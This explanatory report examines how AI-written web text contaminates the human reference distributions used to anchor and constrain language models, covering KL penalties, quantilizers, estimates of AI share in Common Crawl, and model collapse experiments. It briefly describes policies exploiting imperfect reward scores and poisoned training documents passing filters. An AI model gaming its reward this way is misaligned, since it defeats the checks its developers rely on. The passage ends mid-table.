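# What AI-generated text does to human text as a reference for AI behaviour

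## What is a human reference distribution, and what is it used for?

A human reference distribution describes how likely people are to write particular texts or take particular actions. Developers and researchers compare an AI system's behaviour against it. Nobody has managed to write down everything an AI system should avoid, but most people avoid most of it anyway, so a system that stays close to human behaviour should avoid much of it too. Safety researchers have based several proposals on this reasoning, and companies that train language models routinely use a related method.

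For language models, the human side of the comparison comes from text. Before these models were widely used, people had written nearly all the prose on the web, so a developer could treat text gathered there as a sample of human writing. AI systems have now written or edited a growing share of the web's text. Data that people assume to be human is called contaminated when it includes such text. Contamination matters to anyone who uses human text as a standard, because the AI systems being compared with that standard may have produced part of it.

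### From a corpus to a base model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers collect a very large body of documents, called the corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the token that did come next slightly more probable, and repeats this across the corpus. The resulting model is called a base model.

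These predictions give a probability for a whole text, which is the probability of the first token times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A base model is therefore a distribution over texts. One can sample from it and compute the probability it assigns to a given passage.

A base model becomes an assistant through further training, called post-training, which combines example answers, human judgments of which answer is better, and rewards on tasks where a program can check the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives an example of the difference this makes. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and some notes about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B,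 a finished assistant, gave the name and the dates of office in two sentences.

One reason to treat a base model as a model of people is that it can predict the next word better if it infers what sort of person wrote the text. Andreas (2022) makes this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*, pointing out that individual people wrote the documents in the corpus, each with some purpose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues similarly in a post on *the persona selection model* that to continue a web forum discussion well, a model has to simulate the goals, styles and temperaments of the people in it.

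*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a base model as predicting what a camera would record, where the camera is the whole procedure by which developers collect, filter and tokenise text. This matches the previous account as long as people write all the recorded text. Once software writes some of it, a model has to predict the software's text too in order to predict the record well, and nothing in the training objective favours the human text.

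### Direct imitation

The simplest way to use a human reference is to have an AI system copy it. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) consider the goal "do what a trusted human would have done", where the human has some time to think. They call this a plausible candidate for a safe goal, because if the system achieved it, the world would be no worse off than if the trusted person had held the system's capabilities.

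Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that sees a long record of one person's answers to questions and must answer new questions as that person would. During training, a second system could judge each answer by guessing whether the person or the machine produced it. If the judge can assess grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to be grammatical. Taylor and colleagues are also unsure that imitation would work for hard tasks such as designing a new jet engine, since copying an engineer may require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to build than a system that does the engineering.

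Hubinger and colleagues apply the idea to base models. They propose prompting a powerful model to predict people doing difficult work in a world without AI systems. They expect text written only by people to be fairly safe to predict, but firmly reject that assumption for text written by AI systems. Their proposal therefore needs a model that can still tell human text from AI text.

### An anchor in further training

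Developers usually want more from a model than a likely continuation of web text, so they train it further to earn a reward, for instance a score from a second model that estimates human ratings. Such scores are imperfect. A model that trains hard on them finds outputs that score well and are bad: Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well and arrives at extremely wrong answers. The common remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which then serves as an anchor. The model in training, known as the policy, maximises

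reward − β × KL(policy || reference)

where β sets the price of departure. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible outputs x. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give bits.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, one ordinary and one odd. The reference gives the ordinary answer 90% of the time and the odd one 10%. The policy gives each half of the time. Then

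KL(policy || reference) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

With the order reversed, the sum is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The training objective uses the original order because it heavily penalizes the policy for doing often what the reference does rarely. If the reference gave the odd answer 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, the penalty on the same policy would rise from 0.51 to about 2.76 nats, while the reversed sum would rise only from 0.37 to 0.69. If the reference never gave the odd answer, the penalty would be infinite.

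The objective also has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose that the odd answer earns a reward of 1 and the ordinary answer earns 0, with the reference again at 10% and 90%. At β = 1 the best policy gives the odd answer about 23% of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so more than 99.9% of the time. So the anchor forbids only what the reference rules out completely. Everything else has a price, and a large enough reward will pay it. (There is a further difficulty when the anchor merely imitates trusted people, since Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that closeness to the imitation does not guarantee closeness to the people.)

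### The base distribution of a quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed a design with a firmer limit, called the quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by how well it expects them to score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks among those at random in proportion to their base probabilities. The base distribution might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to perform them, according to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes an optimiser that picks the best action in that distribution.

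Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, formally states the central property of quantilizers, that no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the base distribution. If people would take some disastrous action once in 10,000 cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 1,000, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 100. Expected harm increases by at most the same factor. Nobody needs to know in advance which actions are disastrous, as long as they are rare in the base distribution.

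Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In each, the score given to the system differed from what the designer wanted. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the difference in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. A "human" distribution can also be narrow in practice. The demonstrations for the hopping robot came from Carey and one student volunteer.

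There are doubts about whether the method is worth using. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly across the board reduces performance too much for the safety it provides. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model, but finds little advantage over using that model directly. For the study of contaminated text, the quantilizer is useful mainly because its guarantee is explicit. Every number in the guarantee is a multiple of a number in the base distribution, so an error in the base distribution carries over into the guarantee. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out the method's appeal but asks where such trusted distributions would come from, and a base model trained on human text is an obvious candidate.

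### Which model serves as the anchor

An anchor is often less closely tied to human text than these proposals suggest. Cohen and colleagues describe current language models as anchored to a purely predictive base policy. Two years later, Lambert reports that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already been through the first stage of post-training, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. When the reference is the instruction-tuned model, the policy stays close to an assistant that was trained from a base model, which in turn learned from a corpus written partly by people.

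*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested how well many models predict human responses in a dataset called Psych-201, and found that post-training made their predictions worse across model families, sizes and training objectives. The gap between base and post-trained models was wider in newer generations, even though the base models had improved. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites an earlier finding that post-trained models were far worse than base models at predicting opinions when given no examples.

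The loss is uneven, however. *SimBench* (2025) compared model answers with the spread of human answers to the same questions. Base models tended to be more accurate than instruction-tuned models where people disagreed, and less accurate where people largely agreed. An instruction-tuned anchor may therefore represent the most common human answer quite well but misjudge how often people give other answers. Those errors would be a problem for a safety limit that depends on how rare an action is.

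Part of the explanation may be that post-training aims at people's preferences, while a human reference distribution describes their behaviour. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) separates preferences, meaning which of several responses people judge to be better, from behaviour, meaning the responses people would give themselves. Most people, for example, would rather read a patient and well-organised reply than write one.

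### How AI text reaches the reference

AI text can change a human reference by three routes, and each calls for a different remedy.

**Mixing** happens when AI text enters the corpus alongside human text and the base model learns the mixture, which takes only one round of training. The overall AI share of the corpus (measured in the next section for several kinds of text) can mislead, because a prompt selects only part of the mixture. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. An exceptionally strong game was evidence of an exceptional human player in 1990, but of a machine by 2022. Similarly, a request for unusually capable work may draw mainly on AI text, even if that text is a small minority of the corpus. Developers could in principle remove the AI text if they could identify it.

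Feedback occurs when a model's output trains a successor, whose output trains another. Small errors in the first model can then accumulate over the generations, whereas mixing alone adds a fixed amount of AI-generated text to one corpus. Feedback can happen without the open web. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* notes that post-training often relies on model-generated responses, and that training on generated text can pull a model away from human writing. The main factor is how much new human text enters at each round.

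People who read AI text every day, or who accept AI writing suggestions, may adopt its vocabulary and its ways of arranging an argument in their own writing. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not filter out this writing, because humans wrote it, so the human reference would still shift. Only writing from before the change, or from people it has not reached, would preserve the earlier habits.

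### Inaccurate, or no longer independent

A reference is inaccurate when its probabilities differ from what people would write or do. A researcher can test this by collecting new responses from people and comparing them with the model's. A reference lacks independence when the systems it is used to judge have helped to shape it, which new responses from people may not reveal.

A reference can be accurate without being independent of the assistant, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people use a certain evasive phrase in 1% of their answers to some question, and that an assistant uses it in 30%. The assistant's divergence from the human rate is about 0.78 nats. If the assistant then writes half of the corpus, the reference rate rises to 15.5% and the divergence falls to about 0.07 nats, although the assistant has not changed. In this case the reference has lost both accuracy and independence.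 Suppose instead that people pick up the phrase from the assistant until they also use it 30% of the time. A base model trained only on human text would then be perfectly accurate but not independent, and the measured divergence would be zero.

Conversely, a model trained only on Victorian newspapers would be free of AI influence but a poor guide to how people write today.

Which property matters depends on the use. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents needs the reference to be accurate, and if respondents have begun to sound like chatbots, the model should too. A developer who uses the reference to check or restrain an AI system also needs it to be independent of that system, because if the reference shifts with the system, comparing the two won't show how far the system has moved. Independence is a matter of degree. Most corpora contain the output of many models,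 and text from a rival's model compromises the comparison only to the extent that it behaves like the system being checked. In the extreme case, a model treats the text it is predicting as its own output, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that any output then counts as a correct prediction.

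## How much of the text that models learn from is written by AI?

In August 2026, about 24% of web pages with a substantial amount of text contained writing that an AI system had produced or edited, according to the most detailed estimate so far. Other recent estimates range from 10% to 50%, mostly because researchers counted different pages. These figures don't measure the AI share of a training corpus, because developers combine pages from many years, filter them, and sometimes add text they generated with a model for training.

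Nearly all the measurements start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies publicly reachable web pages about once a month. Developers build many training corpora from it, so it is a natural place to look for AI text that future models will learn from. The archive lacks pages that require a login and pages on sites that block crawlers, so it holds little from the large social media platforms.

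### An estimate of the share of pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5.1 million pages from the 71 crawls that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. It includes only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, roughly 80 English words, after software removed menus and similar material. About 58% of captured pages meet this threshold. The paper counts a page as AI text whether a language model wrote it or only revised it.

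Two detectors scored the pages. Open Pangram, a language model trained to recognise AI writing, scored all of them, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, scored those containing English. Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag differs from the share that contains AI text. If p is the true share, then

flagged share = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

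A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI pages that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. If a detector with 70% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate flags 20% of a crawl, the true share of AI pages is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 23%.

Visokay and colleagues fitted a statistical model that makes this kind of correction separately for different kinds of page. They took false-positive rates from the 30 crawls before 2022, when the web held so little AI text that nearly every flag had to be a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those crawls and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The researchers then ran a commercial detector from the same company on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, which supports treating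 the early flags as mistakes. The researchers measured sensitivity on collections of known AI text. Open Pangram caught 72% of the fully AI-generated English text in one collection, but only 36% of the non-English AI text in another.

The corrected share for August 2026 is 23.6%. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Visokay and colleagues give a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for the AI share, which is narrower than the real uncertainty. When a detector flags more pages, either the web contains more AI text or the detector has become more likely to flag newer human pages, and the crawls alone can't show which. The main model assumes that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Variants that keep this assumption and let the AI share change over time give estimates between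 22.3% and 24.2%. A variant with no shift gives 27.7% but fits the data worse. In a small trial that let the false-positive rate drift gradually instead, the estimated share ranged from 9% to 22% and declined late in the series. The data did not favour either gradual drift or a single shift.

Binoculars helps little here because, according to the fitted model, it performs close to chance on web pages from before 2022. The estimated level therefore depends heavily on one detector and on the assumption of a single shift. The spread of AI text since 2022 is much less doubtful, since even 9% is several times the estimate of about 2% for December 2021.

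### Where the AI text is

English-only pages contain more AI-written text than pages with no English. In August 2026 the estimates were 32.8% and 17.0%, a gap of 15.8 points, up from 0.6 points in February 2023. The non-English estimate is less certain because only one detector scored those pages, it misses much non-English AI text, and the estimate ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% under reasonable changes to the model.

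AI text is also more common on sites that attract few links. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which contains a few hundred sites such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom tier, which consists mostly of small business, local organisation and personal sites. The two lowest-ranked tiers hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the increase since December 2021. Adjusting for language, page length and domain type barely changes these differences.

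A prompt leads a base model to draw on only part of its training data, so its predictions for an English page about a local roofing firm will reflect much more AI writing than its predictions for a government notice.

### Why another estimate is 10%

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, gives a much lower figure. Pew ran the same Open Pangram detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages from July 2026. Because Pew looked only at English, its 10% should be compared with 32.8% rather than 24%, which makes the disagreement larger.

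Much of the gap comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, where there is seldom much for a model to write. If none of those pages contained AI text, and if 58% of English captures pass the length test, as in the archive overall, their 32.8% would fall to about 19% of all English pages. They estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures. Pew's 10% is below that range, although they describe the range as bracketing it.

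Pew also did not correct the share of flagged pages for AI text that the detector missed. This probably explains only a few percentage points. If the detector catches 72% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, about the rate Pew found on pages from before ChatGPT, then a flagged share of 10% implies a true share of about 13%.

The rest may come from how each team used the detector. Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and Pew Research Center counted any page that scored 0.2 or more. Visokay and colleagues chose a threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged 1% of a set of human texts. On web pages from before 2022, their set-up flagged 4.5% of English-only pages, while Pew's flagged about 1%. Either Pew's threshold is stricter in practice, or the detector scores pages differently because Pew gave it the whole body text and Visokay and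 colleagues gave it only the extracted main text. A set-up that flags fewer human pages will usually catch fewer AI pages too.

The two studies agree better on where AI text is common:

| Domain type | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 | Pew Research Center, English, 2026 crawls |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

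Pew's 10% is best read as a low estimate for all kinds of English pages. The higher estimate is probably a better starting point for training data, because pages without much text add little to a corpus.

Word counts give a rough check that needs no detector. Pew found that em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as at the start of 2023, and that the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. But such counts are only loosely related to the share of text written by AI. Words typical of AI text, such as "delve" and "testament", nearly doubled in frequency between Pew's samples for early and mid-2023, when the detector flagged under 3% of .com pages. Their frequency has risen much more slowly since.

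### New pages and all pages

A crawl includes pages from throughout the web's history, and most of the older ones cannot contain AI text. Pew found signs of AI authorship on 35% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl that were dated after ChatGPT's release, the same share that Dolezal and colleagues had found among newly published websites. If older pages contained no AI text and dated pages were typical, Pew's figures of 10% for the whole crawl and 35% for newer pages would imply that about 29% of the crawl was published after ChatGPT's release (0.10 / 0.35). However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that they are not a random sample.

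The marketing agency Graphite published the highest estimate in May 2026, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. It took 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, each at least 100 words long and dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the results of three AI detectors. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, 36% of new articles were written mainly by AI. The share reached 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and has stayed near 50%, with 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

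Each of Graphite's detectors wrongly flagged less than 2% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed less than 2% of articles that three recent models had written. Graphite did not test them on AI drafts that a person had reworked. It also sampled only articles with markup that identifies them as articles to other software, which favours sites that publish in bulk for search engines because they have good reason to add it. Other kinds of new text contain much less AI writing. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found AI use in roughly 9%.

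Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) presented the plateau as a sign that the feared takeover of online writing has not happened, at least so far. This is only mildly reassuring for training data, because even if AI's share of new pages stays constant, its share of all pages keeps rising towards that level. For example, if an archive has 1,000 pages, 100 of them by AI, and gains 200 pages a year, half by AI, the AI share rises from 10% to 17% after one year, 21% after two and 30% after five, and continues towards 50%.

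In this example growth slows each year, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that it nearly doubled after January 2025. The AI-written share may have levelled off for articles but not for other pages, such as descriptions of products and services. Site owners may also be using AI to revise old pages, which would raise the AI-written share of all pages without adding new ones. Part of the acceleration may also come from the detector. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

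### From the web to a training corpus

Before training on web crawls, developers extract the text, remove duplicates, discard pages that look poor, and combine what is left from many crawls. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) studied two widely used corpora built this way, FineWeb-Edu (crawls from 2013 to 2025) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). They ran an AI detector over documents from each crawl and averaged its scores by year. In both corpora, the estimated probability of AI text was flat until ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. The frequency of four tell-tale expressions, including "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model", followed the same pattern.

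So AI text reaches the corpora in growing amounts, despite the filtering. The scores do not show how much, because Thomas and colleagues did not correct them for detector error, and an average score is not the share of documents written by AI. They also found that the length, vocabulary and topics of documents were already changing well before 2022, so a difference between old and new parts of a corpus is not in itself evidence of AI influence.

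A corpus usually has a lower share of AI text than the latest crawl because much of it is older. FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus that *EngGPT2* (2026) describes as a source of training data, combines 96 crawls from summer 2013 to April 2024. If a developer took nine-tenths of a corpus's pages from crawls with no AI text and one-tenth from crawls in which 24% of pages contained some, only 2.4% of the pages in the corpus would contain AI text.

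Developers have a reason to give newer text more weight, however. Thomas and colleagues trained models either on all FineWeb data up to a given date or on only the last five years of it, then tested how well the models predicted the next year's text. The models trained on recent data usually did better on web pages and medical abstracts, but not clearly on scientific papers from arXiv. The researchers suggest sampling older data less often while keeping some of it. This has a drawback for developers who also want a human reference, because it gives more weight to the years with the most AI text.

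### Pages and tokens

A base model learns from tokens, so a long page influences it more than a short one. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more, 16.7% of pages with 150 to 299 words, and 15.2% of shorter pages. If pages in these groups averaged 800, 220 and 100 words (invented figures), pages with AI text would make up about 24% of all pages but 28% of all words.

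That calculation gives too high a figure because it treats every word on such a page as AI-written, even though a person wrote some of these pages and a model only edited them. In a test set of essays and scientific texts that people wrote with a language model, the model had produced 77% of the tokens in the median text, and Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts. It also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which the model had produced less than a quarter of the tokens. The AI share of tokens could therefore be higher or lower than the share of pages, depending on how much of a typical flagged page a model wrote. The difference by length is also uncertain, because detectors work less well on short texts and the statistical model assumes that they catch the same proportion at every length.

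### What filters do to the share

Quality filters change the AI share whenever they keep AI and human pages at different rates. If α is the share before filtering, and the filter keeps a fraction a of AI pages and h of human pages, the share afterwards is

αa / (αa + (1 − α)h)

A filter that keeps AI pages twice as often as human ones would raise the AI share from 24% to 39%, and one that keeps them half as often would lower it to 14%. Either is plausible. Filters that select for clear, well-organised prose may favour AI text, which tends to have those qualities. Filters that discard thin commercial pages may remove much of it, since AI text is most common on sites that few others link to.

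There is little direct evidence about fluent AI text. Thomas and colleagues report that the average educational score of documents in FineWeb-Edu has hardly changed over the years, but the dataset only includes documents that scored high enough to pass its filter, so a steady average is not surprising.

Filters do remove most machine text of a cruder kind. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. The text comes from a Markov process, which picks each word according to the few words before it, and makes little sense beyond a short phrase. A reproduction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages. The researchers then searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb itself, from two crawls that had captured 36 maze pages, and found one maze page. FineWeb's language filter had rated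 that page as English with a confidence of 0.985.

Text from a current language model is far more coherent than this, so filters that look for broken prose are unlikely to reject it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also found that documents altered in published poisoning attacks, which try to corrupt a model through its training data, passed the filters about as often as the clean versions. It concludes that developers need to check whether content is correct or where it came from.

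### Text that developers add on purpose

Developers add some AI text to a corpus deliberately. Nemotron-CC, for example, includes synthetic text, which a model generated for use in training. Thomas and colleagues excluded this text and translated text from their analysis, so the rise they measured in Nemotron-CC comes only from the web pages.

Each developer decides how much synthetic text to add to its training data, and measurements of the web cannot show how much that is. The amount added can easily exceed the amount of AI text collected by accident. Suppose that 10% of the tokens in a collection of web text are AI-written, and that a developer adds synthetic text until it makes up a quarter of the corpus. The AI share becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 32.5%, and most of it was added deliberately.

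Developers can easily identify synthetic text they generated themselves. A developer who wanted a base model as a human reference could train a separate one without that text, and would not need a detector to remove it. The training data would still include AI text from web pages.

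## What happens when models are trained again and again on model output?

A model trained only on another model's output loses some of the rare content in the original human text. If its output then trains a third model, and so on, the losses build up until most of the variety has gone. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In the early stage, a model loses the rare content, or the tail of the original distribution. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less.

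Collapse is easiest to study in the replace regime, where each generation of models is trained only on the newest data. Researchers train a first model on human text, sample a new corpus from it, train a second model on that corpus, and repeat. Developers rarely work like this, but the regime shows how errors pass from one generation to the next.

### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error.

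The main source of error is finite sampling. A corpus sampled from a model leaves out some of what the model could have produced, and the rest appears slightly too often or too rarely. The error shrinks as the sample grows and would disappear with an infinite sample.

A model has limited capacity when it is too simple to represent its data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two equal peaks will be highest in the gap between them, however much data there is. If this is the only source of error, the distortion doesn't grow after the first generation, because a bell curve can fit the output of another bell curve perfectly.

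Training is imperfect when it doesn't find the best model that the capacity allows, for instance because of the training objective or a bias in the algorithm that adjusts the model. This error would remain even with unlimited data and capacity.

These errors interact. A larger model may average out the noise in a sample, or it may fit the noise more closely and pass it on.

### How a rare phrase disappears

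Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse by itself. Suppose that a corpus consists of n phrases, and that a very simple model gives each phrase a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus. A phrase with probability 1/n should appear about once in the next corpus of n phrases. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/n, so the chance that all n draws miss it is

(1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

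The next model then gives the phrase a probability of zero, so the phrase cannot appear in any later corpus. A neural network seldom gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so one might still produce the phrase occasionally, but its training data would contain no information about how often people used the phrase.

More frequent phrases last longer. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that a phrase that occurred λ times in the original corpus survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λg), where g is 1 for the first generation and falls roughly as 2/k after that. For rare phrases in a large corpus the true probability is close to this bound, which gives the following values:

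| Occurrences in the original corpus | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

The time it takes to lose a phrase is therefore roughly proportional to how often it occurred at first. Suresh and colleagues also tested their bounds on simple word-sequence models of Wikipedia text, which produced a million tokens per generation, and the bounds closely matched the results.

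Repeated sampling eliminates most rare phrases but, on average, leaves their combined frequency unchanged. If 1,000 phrases each appear once in the original corpus, they will still appear about 1,000 times in total after ten generations, but only about 160 of them will be left, each appearing about six times on average. A researcher who measured only their combined frequency would miss this loss. If the process runs long enough, a single phrase takes over the whole corpus, and each phrase's chance of being the last one equals its original probability.

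### How a spread narrows

Something similar happens to quantities that vary continuously. Suppose that a model fits a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) to n samples, draws n new samples from it, and fits another. The standard method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean is always at least as close to the samples as the true mean is, so the estimate comes out slightly too small, at (n − 1)/n of the true variance on average. After t generations, the expected variance is

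(1 − 1/n)^t × the original variance

With n = 100, 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, the same loss takes 10,000 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the variance estimate but does not prevent collapse. The expected variance then stays at its original value, but only because the variance grows very large in a few runs. In the median run with n = 100, about 36% of the variance remains after 100 generations, and Shumailov and colleagues prove that it eventually falls to zero with probability 1. The mean also drifts from its starting point because nothing corrects it.

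Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse may be very slow when models train on large samples and estimate well. This is reassuring for common content, but less so for behaviour that people describe only a few times in an entire corpus. Whether a phrase survives depends on how many times it appears, so a larger corpus does not help a phrase that still appears only once.

### The founding experiment

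In experiments, neural networks have degraded much faster than they would from sampling error alone. Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model that Meta had already trained on a large corpus, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on WikiText-2, a smaller dataset of Wikipedia articles.

They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next generation. They repeated this up to generation 9 and ran the whole experiment five times.

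Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It was 115 before any fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. In one version of the experiment, later generations trained on none of the original data, and perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly, with plotted perplexities between about 32 and 42. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the retained text, because the model also went through its training data five times in the first version and ten times in the second.

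Later generations produced a larger share of passages that the first model rated as highly probable, which fits the theory. But they also produced passages that the first model would never have written. Given an opening about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Such a model no longer produces rare human text and makes rare errors of its own, so its rare outputs are poor evidence of what people occasionally write.

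To test whether repetition explained the decline, Shumailov and colleagues penalised the model for repeating itself. The model got worse, and its perplexity doubled compared with the original model.

The model generated text by beam search, which probably sped up the loss. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and selects the most probable one it finds. It therefore avoids unlikely text, so some of the tail would have disappeared even if the model had learned the articles perfectly.

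### Images, and the effect of choosing the best output

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied this kind of selection in image models. They trained each generation of models from scratch on the previous generation's images, using one type of model for faces and another for handwritten digits. When they sampled without selection, the quality and diversity of the images fell within five generations. Faint cross-hatching on the faces became stronger with each generation, and by the tenth the digits were illegible.

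They also tried settings that favour typical, good-looking images, which maintained quality but made diversity fall faster. They modelled this by multiplying the variance of a Gaussian by a factor λ before each round of sampling. With λ = 0.9, about 35% of the expected variance is left after ten generations, however large the samples are. In the earlier example with 100 samples, sampling error took 100 generations to remove about as much. People who publish AI text also tend to choose the outputs they like, so this kind of selection may be a better guide than sampling error to what happens on the web.

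### Random numbers that repeat

Part of the fast collapse in some language model experiments comes from an accident in the software. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. Researchers often fix the seed, the value that determines these random numbers, to make their experiments repeatable. If they give one seed to a whole batch of prompts, vLLM uses the same random numbers for every prompt, which boosts the same tokens at the same positions in unrelated texts.

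If the next generation uses the same seed, the effect grows, because fine-tuning makes the boosted tokens more probable and the same random numbers boost them again.

Liu and Han separated the two conditions. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings from Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on those. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations, for two versions of the StableLM model. The share was at least 98% in every case at the start.

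| Same random numbers for every prompt | Same random numbers in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| Yes | No | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| No | Yes | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| No | No | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Diversity collapsed only when both conditions held. Across seven models from five families, repeated random numbers reduced the share to between 4.5% and 38%, while separate seeds kept it at 98% or more. The models themselves also became less diverse. After three generations with repeated random numbers, StableLM-2-1.6B still opened 46% of its texts with the same phrase after Liu and Han switched to separate seeds.

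At least one published result may need to be rechecked. Liu and Han found that a peer-reviewed experiment with a much larger model, Gemma-2-27B, sampled its text with one seed per batch. Three quarters of the texts released for one of its rounds repeat nearly as often as this fault would make them. The fault cannot explain the original result of Shumailov and colleagues, because they generated text with beam search, which does not normally use random numbers.

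Using separate seeds does not make recursive training harmless. With separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han studied drifted slowly, as the theory predicts, but the other three became incoherent within three generations. Their diversity scores stayed high because nonsense can be very varied, so an experiment that measures only diversity would miss this failure.

### Changes that ordinary measures miss

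A model can also change in socially important ways while the usual measures improve. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided evenly among 28 professions. For five rounds, they then had the model write new biographies and trained it on them. In the seeded version, each new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a real one. In the few-shot version, they gave the model three real biographies as examples and had it write a complete new one.

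| Measure | After human biographies | After 5 seeded rounds | After 5 few-shot rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on that round's training text | 16.1 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
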